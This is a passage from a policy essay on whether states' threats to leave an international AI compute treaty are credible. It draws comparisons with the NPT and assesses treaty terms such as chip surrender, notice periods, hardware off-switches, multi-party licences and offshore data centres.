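The finding has weaknesses as a guide to AI. States that trade a lot with the United States often have its protection too, so they have less need of a bomb. The NPT was also gaining members and prestige in the same decades. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but rarely remove them. The United States also did not always carry out its threat. Congress let aid flow to Pakistan from 1981, when Washington wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. This is further evidence that suppliers sometimes put other interests ahead of punishing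 a customer.

Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) finds that American promises to defend West Germany restrained its nuclear ambitions because they were conditional. Many scholars had assumed that such promises were enough by themselves to keep an ally from wanting a bomb. Washington could threaten to reduce its protection if Bonn sought nuclear weapons, and could offer to continue it if Bonn gave them up. A client that could neither defend itself nor find another protector had little choice but to comply. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969.

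If Gerzhoy is right, an American ally's threat to leave an AI treaty could be weak even if the ally had plenty of chips. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all rely on American protection, and Washington could use that protection as leverage to keep them in the treaty without touching their data centres. But the same applies to a nuclear treaty, so this is evidence about the position of allies much more than about chips.

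Both studies suggest that premise 5 draws on an unusual group of states. Governments with a lot to lose seldom publicly threaten to leave a treaty, so the famous threats come from North Korea and Iran, which had already lost most of their trade with the West. The same would probably happen under an AI treaty, where the states most dependent on American cloud computing might complain in private and comply.

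For the nineteen governments judging the minister's letter, the threat to leave is therefore some evidence that the minister's state is less dependent on chip supplies than it looks. Suppose that two of the treaty's twenty members have secretly stockpiled chips, and that when inspectors press them, stockpilers threaten to leave half the time and other members a tenth of the time. If inspectors press all twenty, the expected number of threats is 1 from the stockpilers and 1.8 from the rest. The probability that a member is a stockpiler thus rises from 10% before it threatens to leave to 36% afterward.

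### Taking back what suppliers sold

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, forbids members to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check for diversion to weapons. A state's general safeguards agreement normally lasts only as long as its membership in the treaty, so leaving removes the usual basis for supply.

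The treaty leaves a gap because safeguards on a single shipment can satisfy it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group closed most of that gap in 1992, when it agreed to sell major nuclear items only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear work. Under strong American pressure, it made an exception for India in 2008. A state planning to leave could reasonably hope for similar treatment if it was important enough.

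American law goes further and covers goods already delivered. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear cooperation agreements with non-nuclear states must let the United States demand the return of material and equipment, and of any plutonium made with them, if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council encouraged all exporters to ask for similar rights in case a buyer withdraws from its safeguards agreement.

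Enforcing such a right would be difficult. A supplier cannot ship a power reactor home, and used fuel is so radioactive that moving it safely requires the host's help, which a government that has just left the treaty may refuse. The rules also cover only what a supplier sold and what the buyer made with it. They would not have covered the reactors North Korea built itself at Yongbyon, so the only withdrawal from the NPT did not seriously test the rules.

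The return rules therefore most affect states like South Korea, whose nuclear industry was built on foreign technology. On paper, the rules are harsher than any that chip suppliers have today, since a buyer of Nvidia chips normally owns them outright. A chip is much easier to move than a reactor, but also easier to hide from anyone trying to collect it.

### Plutonium and chips compared

The cases show that dependent and independent states behave differently under nuclear treaties. Premise 5 supports the dependence argument only if the technology also makes it easier for a state to free itself from nuclear suppliers than from chip suppliers. The table compares nuclear and chip supply on the points most relevant to this condition.

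| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Does this make AI exit threats weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of key goods | 6 to 59 for each dual-use good | one for many steps in chipmaking | yes |
| Use of old technology | 1950s reactors are good enough | older chips work, but it takes many more | yes |
| Life of the key asset | plutonium lasts for thousands of years | chips last for some years | yes, but slowly |
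| Amount needed | 4 to 10 kg of plutonium for a warhead | perhaps 100,000 chips for a month | yes |
| Visibility | plants are suspicious but can be small | data centres are large but ordinary | unclear |
| Rivals' progress | does little to reduce a bomb's value | quickly reduces a model's military value | only if the danger is positional |
| Copying | impossible | a stolen or published model copies easily | no |

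Belfield, the source of the supplier figures, adds that the companies at the key steps are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Five governments can coordinate more easily than the 48 in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But counting manufacturers understates the difference between chips and nuclear weapons, because a bomb programme can do without many of the goods on the control lists. North Korea used a design over thirty years old. An old reactor makes the same plutonium as a new one, but an old chip does less work for each unit of electricity and factory space.

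This seems to be the best support for premise 5. North Korea, a poor and isolated country of some 20 million people, built everything it needed to make plutonium. China has an economy hundreds of times larger and has spent heavily on chips since at least 2014, but it still can't make them in the quantity or quality it wants. Few states could ever hope to build everything they would need to make their own chips.

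The difference in quantity supports the same conclusion. Fischer's figures imply that each warhead needs 4 to 10 kilograms of plutonium, which a state can hide in a small building and keep for decades. In the earlier example of a cut-off, 100,000 H100s needed 29 days to pass 10²⁶ operations, and a state has to buy, house and power all of those chips before it leaves the treaty. Belfield also argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them obsolete within years or even months.

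Obsolescence, though, is a problem only in a race. An older AI model may be no match for a newer one in war, whereas ten nuclear warheads deter an invader in much the same way whether rivals have a hundred or a thousand. But if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the leaver's old chips need only reach that level. Better algorithms or a downloaded model would help them do so, while there is no such shortcut for plutonium. Belfield allows that large algorithmic gains would weaken the case for governing AI through chips.

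Visibility is harder to judge. Belfield stresses that frontier data centres are huge, citing a 960-megawatt Amazon campus beside a nuclear power plant. Satellites found North Korea's plutonium reactor, which had an electrical output of only 5 megawatts. Inspectors who find a reprocessing plant have good reason to be suspicious, but a data centre looks the same from above whether it is running a bank's systems or a forbidden training run. Suppliers may therefore see that a state has many chips without knowing that it is preparing to leave the treaty.

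These differences support a narrower premise than the original. Even a very poor government has managed to do without foreign nuclear suppliers, while only China has much prospect of doing without foreign chip suppliers in the next few years. Exit threats should therefore be rarer under an AI treaty, and weaker when they come from the average importer. But this is no reason to consider a South Korean threat to leave the NPT more credible than a Gulf state's threat to leave an AI agreement, because each state would risk losing a supply it could not soon replace. Nor is it a reason to consider a Chinese threat to leave an AI treaty less credible than North Korea's threat to leave the NPT in 1993, when North Korea could already make what the treaty forbade.

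## Treaty terms that change who can threaten to leave

What a government loses by leaving depends partly on the chip industry and partly on what the treaty says about exit and supply. Drafters control only the treaty terms, such as how long a government must wait after giving notice, what it must hand over and who may still sell to it. They could also expose the United States to losses that it does not face today. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 uses some of these terms and mentions several stronger ones.

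### Handing over the chips

Article XV of the draft keeps the usual "extraordinary events" wording and requires twelve months' notice. During those months, a withdrawing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run AI systems above the treaty's limits after it leaves. It must send its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines to a site abroad that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. The rule applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so many universities would have to give up their machines too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

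A state that obeyed would leave with almost no compute, so few governments would fear its exit. If a state gave notice but kept its chips, it would be breaking the treaty while still a member. Governments that hesitate to punish a lawful exit might be more willing to punish a breach, so p, the chance that they carry out their response, should rise.

Suppose the surrender clause raises the probability that the others respond from 0.2 to 0.5. For the dependent state in the earlier credibility table, the value of leaving falls from 52 to 40. Staying is worth 50, so its threat to leave is no longer credible. The United States, as the chokepoint holder, has a C of only 10, so leaving is still worth 60 to it even if the others are certain to respond, and its threat remains credible on these numbers.

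It is also hard to see who would collect American chips if the United States left. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The only other founding member of the Executive Council would be China. Under the draft, cooperation helps a departing state avoid Article XII, which permits sabotage and military strikes. If the United States kept its chips, one nuclear power would ultimately have to threaten another. The same would be true if China left.

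Scher and colleagues cite the UN Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a former treaty member. But the Council acted under the UN Charter, and the United States and China can each veto such a resolution. Scher and colleagues also concede that North Korea left the NPT and continued its weapons programme despite the sanctions. Penalties that could not stop a poor and isolated country are unlikely to make a great power ship its data centres abroad.

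### Four months or twelve

Finke proposes a much shorter notice period because he has different leavers in mind. In his scenario, a country that never signed the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The leading members then want to leave to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale would take twelve. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice. Under a twelve-month rule, the members could have to wait another eight months after the outsider switched on its chips.

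The calculation assumes that construction times will not change and that members cannot prevent or predict the outsider's growth. Finke accepts that members might be able to do so if the treaty included large-scale monitoring of chips. They could then see the outsider coming and give notice earlier, so a longer notice period would harm them less.

A four-month notice period favors a state that already owns chips. In an earlier example, 100,000 H100s took 29 days to pass 10²⁶ operations, so a state with that many could finish a forbidden training run about five months after giving notice, leaving its suppliers little time to agree on a response. A twelve-month period would have been just long enough to cover the time the Netherlands took to follow the American chip controls of October 2022.

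A state that rents its computing might prefer the twelve-month period, as long as sellers kept supplying it. In that time it could build a data centre and fill it with chips, which it could hardly do in four months. The surrender rule in Article XV removes this advantage, because the state would have to give up whatever it had bought.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversial exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is weak support, since it let parties leave and Japan left on the first date allowed. Without a clause, the minister would lose his legal cover for leaving. A great power would lose it too, but Finke assumes that little besides reputation binds such a power anyway.

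Under a narrower restriction in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is at war when its withdrawal notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. In an AI treaty, the same rule would apply to the governments with the strongest reason to leave, but they would also be the least likely to care about breaching it.

Finke's proposed treaty would also expire. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state that wanted a concession could then threaten to refuse renewal instead of threatening to withdraw. If renewal needed everyone's consent, even the minister's small country could end the treaty. With L, the others' loss, at 200 and D, their loss from conceding, at 15, the others would do better to concede even if they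 saw only a 10% chance that he meant it. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide on renewal instead, which would take this power away from everyone outside the group. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, so no state could threaten to block its renewal.

### Chips for members only

Under Article VI of the draft, member states can normally keep their access to chips but lose it if they leave.

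| Goods | Sale to a member | Sale to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | normally approved | normally refused |
| Machines for making AI chips | only if the whole Executive Council agrees | normally refused |
| Other advanced chips | unrestricted | only with permission |

For an importer, such rules raise both S, the value of staying, and C, the loss from a cut-off. The state under embargo in the earlier table had S at 20, E at 30, C at 5 and p at 0.8, which made its threat to leave credible. Suppose membership gives it chips worth 15. S rises to 35, and C rises to 20 because the other members could now cut off those chips. E also rises, to 45, because a state that left unpunished would keep its supply. Leaving is then worth 29, compared with 35 for staying, so the threat is a bluff. China is the obvious candidate for such a bargain.

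The draft restricts chipmaking machines more tightly than chips because chips last only a few years, whereas a member that built up a chip industry could leave and supply itself for many years. The Executive Council must consider the risk that a buyer will withdraw, so a threat to leave would count against a government's application and could lose it the machines even if it never gave notice of withdrawal.

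This rule would bind the United States too. Even sales within a single country need the agreement of the whole Council, and China would have a seat on it. Beijing could therefore block a sale of ASML's machines to a factory in Arizona, or of American machines to an American chipmaker. China's place in today's supply chain gives it no such power. The United States could escape the veto by leaving the treaty, but the Netherlands, if still a member, should then normally refuse to sell to it.

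The Council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. The aim is to stop members from building up stocks that would shorten their breakout time after an exit. If chips wore out at the 15% a year assumed earlier, replacement alone would require between 2.6 and 6.6 million H100-equivalents a year, depending on the estimate of the world total. Nvidia's output in 2026 is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Such a cap would keep the stock of any member that left small, but it would also eliminate most of Nvidia's market.

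Article VI doesn't stop a state outside the treaty from renting chips inside member states, where inspectors would monitor how it used them. Scher and colleagues mention that the parties could add a ban on such rentals and on access to AI models. Without that ban, states that owned their data centres would lose more by leaving than states that rented, which reverses the usual order. An owner would have to surrender its data centres, while a renter could carry on almost as before within the treaty's limits.

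Belfield proposes a similar bargain, the Secure Chips Agreement. States that joined an international AI agency and complied with its rules could import the best chips, and other states could not build up large stocks of them. Belfield expects critics to call this divide unfair, as they do with the divide in the NPT. Big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits, but the agreement would offer China a way out of the current controls.

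The United States has already tried to attach conditions to chip access. Its January 2025 rule on worldwide chip exports, which the Trump administration dropped, offered special licences to cloud companies that met American standards and limited their use of Chinese equipment. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one aim was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure for the long term, before China could offer an alternative. A government that thought a treaty had the same aim might take the chips and keep looking for another supplier.

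### Off-switches

Scher and colleagues list stronger terms that would also bind the leading states. Under one, American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's clusters. Either country could then permanently shut down the other's clusters, so neither could leave the treaty with its compute intact.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. The chip runs while it has recent permission and stops when no new permission arrives. A switch that waits for a stop signal is easy to defeat, because the chip's owner can block the signal.

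Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how to build this into a chip. Thousands of tiny security blocks would sit among the ordinary circuits. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever can approve the chip's use. That authority signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and tops up its allowance, which falls with every operation. At zero, the block stops logic that the chip cannot work without. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, and a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits next to them.

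No working prototype of such a chip exists. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates off-switches as still needing research, and cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread some time between 2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may have its own extreme ultraviolet machines and be able to make good chips without the blocks. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about old chips, which they think engineers could adapt in one or two years if governments were already tracking them.

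American lawmakers have not yet required even a much simpler feature, location verification. The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify where advanced chips are. In November 2026 it was one of three chip measures that Congress might add to the annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). The industry's trade association had called the tracking potentially infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that a sponsor of the Act said Nvidia's engineers had told him privately that they could do it.

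The main technical objection to off-switches is that they may not be secure. Petrie designed the blocks chiefly to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion, and treats a government as a harder opponent. A state that had left a treaty would be that harder opponent, and it would already have the chips and no need to hide. Ansari doubts that even a government could alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more that it would plant a flaw in a whole production run.

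The switch could also disable the chips by mistake. A broken connection would stop licences from arriving, and if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again. Petrie's remedies include licences that last for days, backup keys in several places and, if necessary, carrying licences to the data centre by hand.

Cutting the power to a data centre needs no new technology. Outsiders can confirm that an operator has done so by measuring how much electricity the site draws, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But the operator has to cooperate, and a government leaving a treaty has little reason to order the operator to do so.

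### Licences that need several signatures

An expiring chip licence binds a state only if that state cannot sign it alone. Scher and colleagues suggest that all new AI chips could need approval from several parties to keep running. If a country left the treaty, the others would stop approving its licences. The number of signatures required determines which states can leave and which can blackmail others. The table assumes three signatories, for example the United States, China and Europe.

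| Signatures needed | Could a leaver keep its chips running? | Who could shut down everyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | yes, it would sign its own licences | nobody |
| Any two | only with one ally | any two together |
| All three | only if both others agreed | any one |

If all three must sign, no government can leave and keep its chips working. But a government could then threaten to withhold its signature, and withholding it would do far more harm than leaving. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that one signatory could extract excessive concessions this way. The threat would be most dangerous if that signatory had secretly broken the locks on its own chips, because it could disable everyone else's and keep computing.

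They suggest that chips without a valid licence could fall back to a short list of harmless uses, so that a hospital would not lose its software in a diplomatic dispute. This would make the veto less destructive, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. Ansari classes control by several parties as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when a signatory fails to respond. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts forged licences among the main dangers of such a scheme.

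Each side would also have to trust hardware that the other might have helped design. Aarne and Petrie point out that many people suspect the US National Security Agency of having weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and having the device lock if the two disagree on any output. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped in 1,000 altered devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

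### Clusters on neutral ground

Members could also put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. This resembles the chip escrow that Patell and Guest proposed for the United States. This option needs the least new technology because companies already build data centres abroad. Training is easier to move than services for the public because it doesn't require instant replies.

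If the United States has nine times China's compute, it would have to move eight-ninths of its chips abroad for their loss to leave the two countries level. Moving a tenth would barely affect its threat to leave.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out why Washington might refuse to place chips abroad. Foreign governments can use their own laws to demand data or change how a site operates, and a host could use its control of the chips as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Sites abroad are also harder to defend. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. A treaty would deliberately give the host the power to seize the chips, but the owner would have to trust the host to use that power only after an exit.

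Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* says a Gulf government hosting the chips might try to take control of them, and that it is unclear what rights Washington would keep over their use. A host that held a large part of the world's compute would become a chokepoint holder and could itself threaten to leave the treaty.

### The value of a head start

Aarne and Petrie offer a way to judge whether such terms would hold two rival powers in an agreement. Each power values the agreement at 1, and losing the race at 0. Let V be the value of winning, k the chance that an unrestrained race ends in a catastrophe that is also worth 0 to both, and w the chance that the first to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Defecting pays only if

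V(1 − k)w > 1

They consider V of 1.5 and k of 10% reasonable. For k, they start from a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and they assume the risk would be higher without coordination. With these values, a power should defect only if going first gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. The table shows how much this threshold changes with V and k.

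| Value of winning (V) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 33% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

Two equal rivals each start with a 50% chance of winning, so in most of these cases the agreement survives as long as nobody can get far ahead before the others notice. But if winning is worth three times as much as the agreement and the risk is 10%, a rival does better by defecting, even without a head start.

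Aarne and Petrie are describing secret cheating, whereas a state that gives notice warns everyone and gets little or no head start. At a 50% chance of winning, with V at 1.5 and k at 10%, leaving is worth about 0.68, so an open threat to leave and race would be a bluff. A government that meant to race would do better to cheat secretly. Stricter exit terms would make cheating more tempting unless the treaty also had good inspections.

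Off-switches also call for caution because they can delay the response to cheating. If every chip has one and a state secretly disables its own, its rivals need time to unlock their chips before they can race. Under an agreement without off-switches, they can start racing the same day inspectors catch the cheat. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on inspection would probably be more stable, provided it really dealt with the dangers.

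Counting defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look safer than it is. Aarne and Petrie admit that most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing the race were worth 0.3, the threshold would fall from 74% to 68%.

### Would anyone sign?

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the minister's country could leave only by surrendering its chips. It also could not block amendments, which take effect once the Executive Council agrees to them. The other members may only make recommendations. At first, the United States and China could change the rules for all members.

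A chip-dependent state might still sign. If both powers had joined, most sellers would refuse to supply a state that stayed out, and being left behind could be worse than joining, as in Gruber's account of NAFTA. Many states also buy nuclear goods that the supplier has the right to demand back. But even friendly buyers worry about control. IFP, an American technology policy institute, advises Washington to ease these worries by offering data centres inside the customer's country and hardware that keeps the customer's data private. A foreign off-switch would undo much of that reassurance.

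China would be harder to persuade. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained tracking or remote shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. Since China objected to the suspicion of such functions, it would be unlikely to accept them openly unless it held a matching key to American chips. Chinese officials would also remember that Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia later broke.

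The United States has less reason than any other country to accept equal exposure. If its lead gives it an 80% chance of winning a race, with V at 1.5 and k at 10%, racing is worth 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. It should join only if it puts k, the risk of catastrophe, above about 17%, or if the others offer it something extra. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging side could make concessions, and on these numbers a small one would be enough. A larger compute quota for the United States might be sufficient, but Japan's resentment of its battleship quota, set at three-fifths of the American one, shows that unequal quotas can weaken the other side's wish to stay.

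Terms that bind only importers would be much easier to obtain, because suppliers could impose them as a condition of sale. Belfield notes that the states in the Secure Chips Agreement would make all the latest chips and so could require location checks and remote enforcement in every one. The Chip Security Act would be a small step in that direction. It would help the US government find American chips abroad but would give no other government any control over the chips in the United States.
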